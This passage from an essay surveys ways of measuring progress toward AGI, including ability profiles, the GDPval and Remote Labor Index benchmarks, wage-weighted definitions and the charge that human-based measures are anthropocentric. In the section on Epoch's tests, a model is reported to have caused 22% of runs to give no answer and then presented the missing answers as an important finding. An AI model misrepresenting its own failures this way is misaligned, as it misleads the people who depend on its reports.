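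| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | At least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

*Levels of AGI* didn't specify a set of tests for deciding which level a system had reached. In March 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, proposed a way to do this. Shane Legg, who had helped devise the simplicity weighting, is a co-author.

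Burnell and colleagues list ten mental faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs such as speech and actions, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several basic faculties. The evaluation has three stages:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty, using private questions that it can't have seen in training.
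2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms, and present the ten results as a profile.

Both frameworks have ten parts and start from human psychology, but they differ in what they include and how they treat it.

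| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the list | CHC theory | Psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science more broadly |
| Human standard | A highly proficient, well-educated adult | A representative sample of adults with secondary education |
| Speed | 10% of the total | Measured separately, because it also depends on hardware |
| Reading, writing and mathematics | 20% of the total | No faculties of their own |
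| Attention and metacognition | No domains of their own | Two of the ten faculties |
| Result | A total and a profile | A profile |

They could also give the same system very different scores for memory. Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including built-in tools, and to measure how well a system keeps track of information, regardless of how it does so. A model that writes notes and rereads them the next day might do well on such a test, but Hendrycks and colleagues would probably count the notes as a contortion. Burnell and colleagues also acknowledge that a system that looks up historical events on the internet isn't showing that it remembers them, so they want people to have the same tools in any comparison.

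Percentiles give every faculty the same scale, with a clear meaning in human terms, but they can exaggerate small differences. Suppose nearly everyone scores between 95% and 100% at recognizing everyday objects. A system that scores 94% would be near the bottom of the human range, although it makes only slightly more mistakes than people do. Percentiles also can't distinguish two systems that outperform everyone in the human sample, even if one is far better.

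Presenting a profile avoids deciding how much memory counts compared with reasoning, but it still involves weights because each faculty's score combines results from many tasks. Burnell and colleagues say the simplest method is to aggregate the results, but suggest that a statistical model of the system's abilities could be more informative. With either method, someone has to choose the tasks, and a score based mostly on memory for facts would differ from one based mostly on memory for events.

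Burnell and colleagues also suggest how to interpret a profile as a whole. They say that a system below the human median in even one faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in at least some real situations, while a system above the median in all ten will probably do well in many. This rule depends on the lowest score, so most people would fail it. With the same correlation of 0.5 as in that example, only one person in 11 would be above the median in all ten faculties.

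*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* gives three hypothetical sample profiles but no results for real systems. Good tests were still missing for half of the faculties, so Google launched a contest alongside the framework, with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*). The closest thing to a real profile comes from the Wechsler tests described in the previous section, on which most of the models were far stronger at verbal comprehension than at perceptual reasoning.

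Burnell and colleagues expect each faculty to matter in practice. A system that can't plan should have trouble with long tasks, for example, and one with little social understanding should have trouble dealing with people. They acknowledge that researchers still need to test these links. Such tests could also supply better weights by measuring how much worse a system does a particular job when one faculty is weak. The weights would then depend on the job. Long-term memory, for instance, would matter far more for managing a client's affairs over several years than for translating a single letter.

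## Paid work as the set of tasks that defines general AI

OpenAI's Charter (2018) defines AGI by the work it can do rather than by mental abilities such as memory or reasoning, describing it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our principles* (2026) repeats the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, but heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) finds that *Our principles* puts less emphasis on AGI than the Charter did.

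Paid work is an appealing standard because employers pay only for tasks that somebody wants done. Governments also publish wage statistics, so a tester doesn't have to guess how much weight to give each occupation.

### What "most" could mean

The Charter gives no formula. The simplest way to turn it into a weighting is to give each task its share of all wages:

weight(t) = wages paid for task t / total wages

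A task's wages are the hours people spend on it multiplied by their hourly pay. A system passes a task if it outperforms people at it, and it counts as AGI once the tasks it passes account for more than half of all wages.

But "most" could also mean most tasks or most hours. Suppose an economy has five kinds of work, and an AI outperforms people at the first three.

| Work | Hours | Hourly wage | Total wages | Does the AI outperform people? |
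|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal drafting | 10 | $100 | $1,000 | Yes |
| Programming | 20 | $60 | $1,200 | Yes |
| Bookkeeping | 10 | $30 | $300 | Yes |
| Cooking | 25 | $20 | $500 | No |
| Cleaning | 35 | $20 | $700 | No |

This AI outperforms people at 60% of the tasks, which account for 68% of wages but only 40% of hours. The share of tasks depends on how finely the work is divided. If a statistician splits cooking into chopping, frying and serving, the AI outperforms people at three tasks out of seven, or 43%. Splitting a task doesn't change its total hours or wages, so those two measures are more stable. Wages seem closest to what "economically valuable" means, though hours better indicate how many people's working lives would change.

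The Charter also doesn't specify whether a system must beat the typical worker or the best one, or whether its cost matters. For example, an AI might draft better contracts than a lawyer but cost ten times as much. The standard is very high on any of these readings, because no single person can outperform the workers in most occupations. Hendrycks and colleagues call AI that meets such a standard economy-level AI, to distinguish it from the human-level AI they try to measure.

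### Professional tasks: GDPval

Nobody can test an AI on everything employers pay for, so researchers take samples. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, covers the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer (at least 60% of their tasks are digital). Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

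The test works as follows:

1. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turn their own work into tasks, 30 for each occupation. A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck.
2. The AI gets the same request and files and makes its own version, with no chance to ask questions.
3. Other professionals from the same occupation compare the two versions without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or declare a tie. Each comparison takes them more than an hour.

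The published scores cover 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five for each occupation. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals' work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. If a tie counts as half a win, two equally good professionals would each score about 50% against the other, so 50% is roughly human level on this test. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 67% by that measure.

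Wages determine which occupations GDPval includes, but they don't weight the score. Each occupation has five graded tasks and therefore 1/44 of the weight, whether its workers earn a total of $20 billion a year or $200 billion. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the dollar value of each task by multiplying the time it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage. The values range from about $13 to $4,114. Each task now counts for 0.45% of the score, but if tasks were weighted by dollar value, the most valuable would count for 4.7% and the least valuable for about 0.01%.

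A model can also win a comparison without saving a day's work. GPT-5 finished its tasks about 90 times as fast as the professionals, who needed 404 minutes on average. But a professional needs about 109 minutes to check the result, and GPT-5's version was better only 39% of the time. If the professional redoes the rest, the average task takes about 360 minutes, so GPT-5 speeds up the work by a factor of 1.12. For GPT-5.2 Pro, which won 60% of the time, the same calculation gives a factor of roughly 1.5.

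Some failures also do much more harm than others. Professionals who reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost rated about 3% of its failures catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer. These failures count the same in the score as minor ones, such as a slightly dull presentation.

### Whole projects: the Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, buying past work from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and adding some projects from elsewhere. One client wants a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, and another wants an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. On average, a project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost about $600. Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good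 as the freelancer's, and the majority decides.

The best system in 2025, an agent called Manus, succeeded in 2.5% of the projects. Nearly half of all AI submissions were of poor quality, and more than a third were incomplete. One typical failure was a video that lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

Mazeika and colleagues also added up the prices of the projects each system completed, which amounts to weighting by pay.

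| System | Share of projects | Share of total price |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 0.8% |

Grok 4 ranks above GPT-5 by number of projects completed, but below it when projects are weighted by price. Grok 4 completed five projects and GPT-5 completed four, so this is very little evidence about the two models, but it shows how easily a ranking can depend on the weights. Every system in the table also scores lower by price, because the projects it completed were cheaper than average.

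By July 2026 the top score was much higher. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of this improvement probably comes from changes to the test setup. The early tests gave systems an hour per project and little suitable software. The newer tests allow up to 24 hours, provide more than 30 professional applications, and add a second AI agent that criticizes the work before the first agent submits it.

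### Real work at one organization

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Hong, Burnham and Bye graded the results by the standards they use for employees (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was studying.

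A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

### Why the verdicts differ

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are both supposed to sample economically valuable work. In February 2026 the best models won or tied 74% of the comparisons on GDPval but completed only 4% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

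One reason is that the two benchmarks test different kinds of work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, usually delivered as text or office files. The Remote Labor Index leans toward design, video and 3D modeling, because its evaluators need something they can look at or listen to, and AI models are generally weaker with images than with text. Project length seems to matter less than one might expect, since the Center for AI Safety found that success rates didn't fall as the time a human needed went up. Models still fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finish some coding jobs in minutes that would take a person hours. METR's time horizon relies on longer tasks being harder, so it wouldn't fit this set of tasks.

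The tests also differ in how much context they provide. A GDPval request contains all the context the AI needs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Epoch's tasks require the AI to gather much of the context itself, as an employee would.

The standard of success may matter most. On GDPval, an AI can win with flawed work if the professional's version was worse. At Epoch, work that meets 65% of the requirements isn't usable, so it would score 65% if results were averaged but 0% if work had to be usable to pass. The Charter's phrase "highly autonomous" seems closer to the pass-or-fail standard, because an autonomous system shouldn't need someone to repair its work.

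Even perfect scores wouldn't settle whether AI had met the Charter's definition. Brand and Burnham expect that such a system would change jobs rather than replace workers, with people spending more time delegating and checking. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly concludes that, under economic definitions, we can't tell whether AGI has been reached unless there is evidence that AI is replacing labor. That seems a little too strict, because a system could be able to do a job long before employers reorganize around it, and the Charter only requires the ability. But the existing tests measure that ability only on small, well-defined parts of jobs.

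In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) think it is a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where very capable models are worth their price, so their test covers areas such as chip design, law, quantitative trading and AI research, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% when the test came out. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) add that many tasks already don't justify the cost of a model like Fable 5.2. This weighting is sensible for an investor but would be odd for the Charter, because clerks and estate agents do economically valuable work even if nobody makes a fortune by automating it.

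### What a wage measures

Weighting tasks by wages leaves out unpaid work, such as volunteering or caring for a sick relative. It counts childcare by a nanny but not by a parent. If two parents looked after each other's children for $20 an hour, their work would gain weight, though the children would need the same care.

Statisticians partly solve this problem by estimating what it would cost to hire someone for the unpaid work. Twenty hours of child care a week at $20 an hour would count as $400. This works reasonably well for care, although the estimate reflects the low pay of care workers. It works badly for civic tasks like voting or serving on a jury, where hiring a substitute would defeat the purpose.

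Wages also depend on scarcity and bargaining power. If a strike raises crane operators' pay from $40 to $60 an hour, the weight of operating a crane goes up by about half, though the job is no harder or more useful than before. Garment workers with no union may do equally demanding work that counts for far less. Weighting by hours would remove this effect, but then an hour of brain surgery would count the same as an hour of stacking shelves.

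The best reply is that for some purposes actual wages are the right measure, distortions included. An employer who replaces a crane operator with a machine saves $60 an hour, regardless of why the operator earned that much. Wages are therefore a good guide to where companies have a reason to automate and how much income workers could lose, but a much weaker guide to which tasks require intelligence or matter most to people.

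### Weights that move as AI improves

Automation makes a task cheaper, which reduces its weight. Suppose an economy consists of drafting documents and repairing machines, and each earns $100 billion a year. An AI scores 0.4 at drafting and 0.2 at repair, for an average of 0.30. A new model then drafts perfectly but is no better at repair. Competition cuts the price of a document by 90%, and people order twice as many, so spending on drafting falls to $20 billion.

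| Model and weights | Weight of drafting | Weight of repair | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, original weights | 50% | 50% | 0.30 |
| New model, original weights | 50% | 50% | 0.60 |
| New model, current spending | 17% | 83% | 0.33 |
| New model, human wages after people stop drafting for pay | 0% | 100% | 0.20 |

With the original weights, the improvement doubles the score. With weights based on current spending, the score barely rises, and if only human wages count, the better model scores lower than the old one. People now get twice as many documents, yet drafting has lost most or all of its weight. A system could keep improving for years without ever outperforming humans at "most" economically valuable work, because the work it takes over stops counting.

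Something similar has already happened on a small scale at Epoch, where Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try. Dropping a solved task is reasonable for a test of what remains to be automated, but scores from before and after the change then measure different things.

The obvious remedy is to fix the weights in a particular year, as economists do when they track the price of a fixed basket of goods. Mazeika and colleagues do this with a measure that can't go down as AI improves. They call it autoflation, and it is the percentage fall in the cost of completing their original set of projects. If ten projects cost $100 each and an AI can do two of them acceptably for $10 each, the total falls from $1,000 to $820, and autoflation is 18%.

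Fixed weights also have a problem. In 1800 most Americans worked in farming, so by that year's weights, modern farm machinery does a large part of all economically valuable work, yet nobody would call it generally intelligent. Mazeika and colleagues reply that earlier machines couldn't do the new jobs that workers moved into. The electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living, but it couldn't do their next jobs. They argue that an AI that could do all of today's remote work would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs too, provided it hasn't overfitted by learning only the particular tasks in the test. The argument depends heavily on this condition, because a large collection of separate programs could also cover a fixed list of jobs.

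Whether people will keep finding new work is a separate question. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, bets in the newsletter Import AI (2026) that AI is gaining economically useful abilities faster than humans are extending their advantages over it. If Clark is right, current weights and fixed weights should eventually give the same result, because little human work would be left for the weight to move to.

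### Physical work

The Charter doesn't limit AGI to work on a computer, but most of the tests do. GDPval leaves out manual tasks, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out anything that requires someone to be on site. US employers pay well over $10 trillion in wages a year, and GDPval's 44 occupations account for $3 trillion of that, less than a third. A system could outperform people in all 44 and still not meet the Charter's standard of "most" work, measured by wages.

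Some people prefer a narrower definition for this reason. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) uses "AGI" for an AI that matches most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 almost meets this standard. Mollick acknowledges that this excludes physical work, dealing with people, and most jobs, where computer use is only one of many tasks. The definition is clear and useful, but a system that meets it might be far from meeting the Charter's.

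Robots are also improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five tests of robot control. In the three months to November 2026, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43%. In the previous year, it had risen only from 17% to 25%. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places, ahead of systems designed for robots. But most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are still slow.

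### Profit as the test

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI once it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. This definition mattered because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI.

The iPhone would pass this test, since Apple has made far more than $100 billion in profit from it, but nobody thinks this makes a phone generally intelligent. Restricting the test to AI systems might not help, because a program that only chose advertisements might also pass. Profit doesn't measure breadth, since a monopoly on one lucrative task is enough to pass.

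The test can also fail a system that should pass. Suppose ten companies sell equally good AI systems that can do every office job, and competition forces the price down to what the systems cost to run. The systems might replace trillions of dollars' worth of labor while the companies make no profit. The same would happen if a developer gave such a system away.

A profit target is useful in a contract because accountants can check it, but OpenAI and Microsoft moved away from it. Under the agreement they announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. In April 2026 they amended the agreement again so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, which removes at least one large financial reason to argue over what counts as AGI.

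## The objection that human-based measures are anthropocentric

IQ tests, lists of human abilities and wages all take people as the reference point for judging machines. Legg and Hutter object that even modern intelligence tests are "very anthropocentric", because they test only the abilities people consider important for human intelligence. Critics make several complaints under this name, some much stronger than others. Human-based tests may leave out abilities that people lack, penalize machines for working differently, depend on which people set the standard, or reward machines for resembling people.

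### Abilities that people lack

Some AI systems already have abilities that no person has. Burnell and colleagues mention lidar, which senses distances with lasers, and generating images directly. Language models also take in text without seeing, hearing or touching it. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, but it would earn no points for that skill in the ten domains used by Hendrycks and colleagues.

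A human-based test can still show whether a machine can do what people can, but it misleads when someone reads the total as a measure of everything the machine can do. Burnell and colleagues expect to add non-human abilities to later versions of their list. They will have to choose which ones, because the things people can't do are endless and many of them, such as memorizing a trillion random digits, are of little use.

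Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest human chess player, is not objectively good at chess, because computers play far better. This is a good reason not to end a scale at the best human, but comparing Carlsen with computers is still a relative measure. Perfect play would be an absolute standard for chess, but nobody can work it out for most positions, and many tasks have no such standard.

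### The same result by other means

Hendrycks and colleagues treat very long inputs and document search as "contortions" that hide a lack of memory. They test narrow abilities partly because a machine can pass broader tasks by making up for a weakness with a strength. They suggest that real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as the model gains experience. Burnell and colleagues, however, don't mind how a system keeps track of information. They say that short-term and long-term memory are mechanisms of the human brain and may not apply to AI.

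We have good reasons to care about the mechanism. Someone with severe amnesia can keep appointments with the help of a notebook, but the notebook doesn't help with anything they didn't think to write down. Rereading also takes a lot of time. If an assistant's record grows by the same amount every day and it rereads the whole record daily, it will have read 55 days' worth of material after 10 days and 31,375 days' worth after 250 working days. An assistant that remembered would have read only 250 days' worth. Summaries reduce the amount of reading but lose details.

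These are all differences in results, though. A months-long test with a fixed budget would reveal them without a special penalty for long inputs. If a system passed such a test, a zero for memory would mostly reflect that it isn't built like a brain. So the dispute depends largely on whether long inputs fail on work that takes days or weeks, as Hendrycks and colleagues claimed in October 2025. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC Prize's games, in the setup that preserved its reasoning, shows that such workarounds can be very effective, but a game is much shorter than a job that lasts for months.

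The complaint about search is stronger in one respect, because the internet doesn't contain what a user told the system yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that developers can adapt search to private documents, but doubt that looking up facts in a database can replace memory that builds on experience.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) uses the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a machine's solution can't be general if it differs from the human one. A model that had learned a general method of addition would be competent even if no person adds that way, whereas one that had memorized a giant table of sums would not be, because it would fail on new sums. By this standard, a model that uses a long input in place of human-like memory should be marked down if it breaks down as the record grows, but not for differing from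 human memory.

### Failures with an unrelated cause

Millière and Rathkopf describe a second bias, which they call auxiliary oversight. It is the assumption that a model that fails a test must lack the ability the test is for. A student who knows the material may fail an exam because of nerves, and models can fail for unrelated reasons too:

- **Extra demands of the task:** The researchers Hu and Frank tested whether models can tell "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". Models often did better when the researchers compared the probabilities they gave to the two sentences than when they had to say which was better English.
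- **Too little computation:** An experimental model had to decide whether someone needed larger jars because the "jars" or the "glow sticks" were too big. It favored "jars" after a few internal steps and "glow sticks" after more.
- **Interference:** Small networks trained on a form of addition had already learned a general method, but answers they had memorized earlier still got in its way.

Unequal conditions can also distort comparisons with people. In one experiment, people outperformed language models on sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions and training. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

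Almost any failure can be blamed on something other than the ability being tested. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse on letter puzzles when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that these puzzles require counting positions, which the models did badly. Millière and Rathkopf propose looking inside the model to check whether the failure comes from the parts that produce its successes. That is the right test for a scientist who wants to know what a model has learned, but an employer may not care, because a model that can't count will also fail at any job that involves counting.

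### Which people, with which tools

What counts as "human level" depends on which humans are tested. Hernández-Orallo notes that testers use different IQ tests for small children and for people with disabilities. The standard can also change between countries. When the psychologist Lewis Terman adapted the first modern intelligence test, from France, he found that its age norms didn't suit American children. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral. Their knowledge questions include who the president of the United States is and what the civil rights movement wanted, so a well-educated adult in Vietnam might lose points that an American would get.

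Human level also depends on which tools people can use. A system that answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly would be above human level if the median person answers 60 from memory, but below it if the median person answers 80 with a calculator. Giving people the same tools as the AI, as Burnell and colleagues propose, is fair for a calculator but makes less sense when the tool is an AI. People who could consult the latest model might copy its answers, and human level would then rise with every release. Another gap, which *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out, is that Hendrycks and colleagues don't specify whether it is enough for a system to perform well when someone prompts it.

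The best reply is that a reference point can be arbitrary and still useful, as the foot is for measuring length. Evaluators can specify the population, the year and the tools, and track progress against that standard. Such a standard works less well for announcing that AI has reached human level, because a system near that level may pass by one reasonable standard and fail by another. The ambiguity matters much less for a system that outperforms nearly everyone, whatever tools they have.

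### Resemblance to people

The complaint that a test measures humanness rather than intelligence began with the Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations and try to tell a machine from a person. To pass, a machine may have to deliberately make typing errors and do arithmetic slowly. Legg and Hutter recall that judges in one such test mistook a person for a machine, partly because the person knew too much about Shakespeare.

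Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, puts human IQ tests for AI in the same category as the Turing test. That seems wrong for most ability tests, because human mistakes earn no credit on them, and the robot PERI would not lose marks for solving a block puzzle in seconds.

Some items do reward resemblance to humans. Hendrycks and colleagues give 3% of their total score to the quality of a system's voice, including whether it sounds natural rather than robotic. GPT-5 got two of those three points. A natural voice is useful in a machine that talks to people, but it is hardly evidence of general intelligence.

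### Why use a human standard at all

Hendrycks and colleagues start from people because humans are "the only existing example" of general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues consider this circular, since it defines generality in human terms and then uses humans as the model of it. Millière and Rathkopf take a middle position, accepting that researchers must begin by looking for human abilities in machines but treating those abilities as a template for the search, not as requirements. This seems right, because we can't tell from one example which of its features are essential. People have separate systems for short-term and long-term memory, but we can't learn from people alone whether every general intelligence would need them.

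A better defense of human-based measures is that AI will operate in a world that people built for themselves, full of stairs, forms, contracts and conversations. Burnell and colleagues similarly argue for comparing systems with educated adults because real situations call for knowledge and skills that people usually develop by adulthood, often through schooling.

This defense supports testing machines on human tasks, but it doesn't support requiring them to use human methods. A delivery robot has to get up the stairs, but it doesn't need legs to do so. The defense also doesn't justify ignoring abilities that people lack. A system that could read in one afternoon every contract a large company had ever signed would matter a great deal to that company, even though no employee could do the same.

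### Human choices in the simplicity weighting

Legg and Hutter's own measure also contains human choices, beginning with the reference machine. They borrowed rewards from the way people train animals, and they acknowledge that this mixes up solving a task with finding out what the task is. A language model might do a task immediately if someone explained it, yet score badly because it was slow to infer the goal from rewards. Millière and Rathkopf would presumably call inferring the goal an extra demand of the task. A test that mentions no human ability can therefore still favor one kind of machine over another.

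Legg and Hutter also defend their weights by citing number-series questions from IQ tests, the same kind of test they criticize as anthropocentric. Human judgment also helps them rule out alternatives, as when they remark that if success were measured by number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion, because it conflicts with what people already mean by intelligence.

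Legg and Hutter's measure is less anthropocentric than human-based ones, because its weights don't refer to human abilities and a machine with completely unfamiliar senses could get a high score. But people invent every definition, so a human origin can't be enough to discredit one. Legg and Hutter's measure also involves human judgment, so its supporters can't dismiss a rival just because people's interests shaped it.

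### Proposals to replace the human standard

Several researchers want to stop using people as the standard. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) analyzed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that language describing models as human-like was common and growing. They want researchers to question five assumptions, including the assumption that language models should take tests meant for people.

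Sühr and colleagues compare such tests to a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero doesn't mean the robot is dead. They want new tests based on traits that distinguish AI models from one another. They see an advantage over psychology, because researchers can change a question and give it to the same model again, or control what a model learns in training. They also list unsolved problems, including how to define a representative sample of models when many of the roughly 4,500 on one public leaderboard derive from a few originals.

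New tests would also need weights. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so law counts almost six times as much in a simple average. Sühr and colleagues see no reason to think that law is a better indicator of general intelligence than chemistry.

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) keeps people in the evaluation, but as the AI's partners instead of its rivals. It argues that existing tests rarely reward a system for asking clarifying questions, admitting uncertainty or helping someone learn. It also argues that the most accurate AI can make a team worse if people can't predict its mistakes. Suppose one system is right 90% of the time and its user catches a fifth of its errors, while another is right 85% of the time and its user catches four fifths. If the users correct every error they catch, the first team is right 92% of the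 time and the second 97%.

Wang would measure how fast a system's performance improves with experience, not how good it is at one moment. People who improve faster also tend to perform better, because everyone starts from a similar point. Machines start from different points, so one program can score 90 on a test without ever learning anything, while another rises from 20 to 60 in a month. Wang considers the second program more intelligent. Wang also thinks that testing a robot on human problems would be "totally pointless" if its senses were very different from ours, but concedes that any practical test has to use specific problems and that choosing them introduces bias.

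Goldfeder and colleagues also emphasize learning. They propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which they define as the ability to learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. They expect specialized systems to do best, and argue, for example, that the same AI should not both predict how proteins fold and do the laundry.

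This removes the human ceiling but keeps the human reference point, since half of the definition still consists of tasks that people can do. It also still requires a choice of weights. Suppose one system learns a new game in an hour and a new laboratory technique in 100 hours, while another needs 10 hours for either. With equal weights, the first averages 50.5 hours and the second 10. If games have 95% of the weight, the first averages about 6 hours and ranks higher.

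Goldfeder and colleagues count tasks outside the human range only if they have "utility", to exclude an endless supply of useless ones. They leave the term undefined but mention economic value and social agreement as possible criteria. Under either criterion, people would still decide which non-human abilities count.

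## Whether intelligence is a natural quantity or a value-laden concept

Arguments over how to weight tasks often rest on a disagreement about what intelligence is. On one view, it is a quantity like temperature, which exists whether or not anyone measures it. Early thermometers filled with different liquids gave slightly different readings, but the readings rose and fell together, and in 1848 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a scale that doesn't depend on any particular liquid. If intelligence is like this, some weightings are closer to the truth than others, and researchers should look for the best one. On the other view, calling something intelligent is partly a way of valuing it, so anyone who chooses weights is judging which abilities are worth having.

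Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) describe a similar divide among AI researchers in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*. Intelligence realists think intelligence is one universal capacity that researchers can measure in any system, while intelligence pluralists think it is many context-dependent capacities that no single measure can capture. Pluralism is compatible with intelligence being a matter of fact, since strength and stamina are also separate capacities and both are matters of fact. But a pluralist who wants a single score still has to decide how much each capacity counts.

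### Thick concepts

The philosopher Bernard Williams coined the term "thick concept" for a concept that describes and evaluates at once. Someone who calls an act cruel condemns it and describes it, roughly, as causing suffering without concern for the victim. "Wrong" is a thin concept because it condemns an act without describing it. Väyrynen (2025), in *Thick Ethical Concepts*, also counts practical concepts such as "shrewd" and concepts about belief such as "gullible" as thick. "Intelligent" seems to be thick too. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that it is, because judging whether behavior is intelligent always involves judging whether it is desirable.

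Some words both describe and evaluate, and philosophers disagree about whether the evaluation is part of the word's meaning or comes only from how people use it (Väyrynen, 2016). If it comes only from use, researchers could describe intelligence without praising it. Some of the praise does seem separable, since a detective can call a fraudster intelligent without approving of fraud.

Values are harder to remove from the choice of what the word "intelligence" covers. Most people think proving a theorem shows more intelligence than memorizing a phone book, but someone who placed no value on understanding might not see why.

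### Objectivity without value freedom

Anna Alexandrova examines the same problem in research on well-being in *Can the science of well-being be objective?* One example is the finding that people with long commutes have lower well-being. Some psychologists measure well-being by the balance of pleasant and unpleasant emotions, some by people's satisfaction with their lives, and others by how well people function. A researcher who picks one of these takes a position on what makes a life go well. Alexandrova calls such findings "mixed claims", meaning empirical claims about causes or correlations in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgment. If intelligence is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, then "larger models are more intelligent" is a mixed claim too.

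Values can also influence science without becoming part of its claims. A company that cares about medicine may build a test of medical questions, but a model's accuracy on that test is an ordinary fact. A value judgment becomes part of the definition of intelligence when someone makes the test count for 20% of a score called intelligence.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought scientists could avoid value judgments by separating estimates from endorsements. "GPT-5 scores 57% when ten abilities are weighted equally" is an estimate that anyone can check, but someone who says "GPT-5 is 57% of the way to general intelligence" is endorsing the weights. The distinction is useful, but people easily go from the first statement to the second when a score has an impressive name.

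Alexandrova calls a claim mixed only if it depends on moral, prudential, political or aesthetic values, and she treats simplicity and generality as cognitive values. Legg and Hutter weight tasks by simplicity, so by her definition their weights need not be value-laden, and not every weighting expresses a judgment about which abilities are worth having. Such a judgment may still be involved when someone argues that the resulting number should be called "intelligence", or chooses a reference machine to suit a purpose because nobody has found a uniquely natural one.

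Alexandrova wants to keep mixed claims in science and proposes three rules for them, which carry over to AI scores:

1. **Uncover the value judgments in the measure.** The publisher of a score would state the weights and the reasons for them.
2. **Check whether the result depends on disputed values.** The publisher would recalculate the score with weights that critics prefer.
3. **Consult the relevant parties.** For an index of medical AI, these would include patients as well as doctors and developers.

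*Can the science of well-being be value free?* adds that such research can be legitimate without finding the one correct account of well-being. This is a realistic standard for AI scores. A score that meets it is objective in that the procedure is open and fair, which is a weaker kind of objectivity than that of a temperature reading.

### When the weights hardly matter

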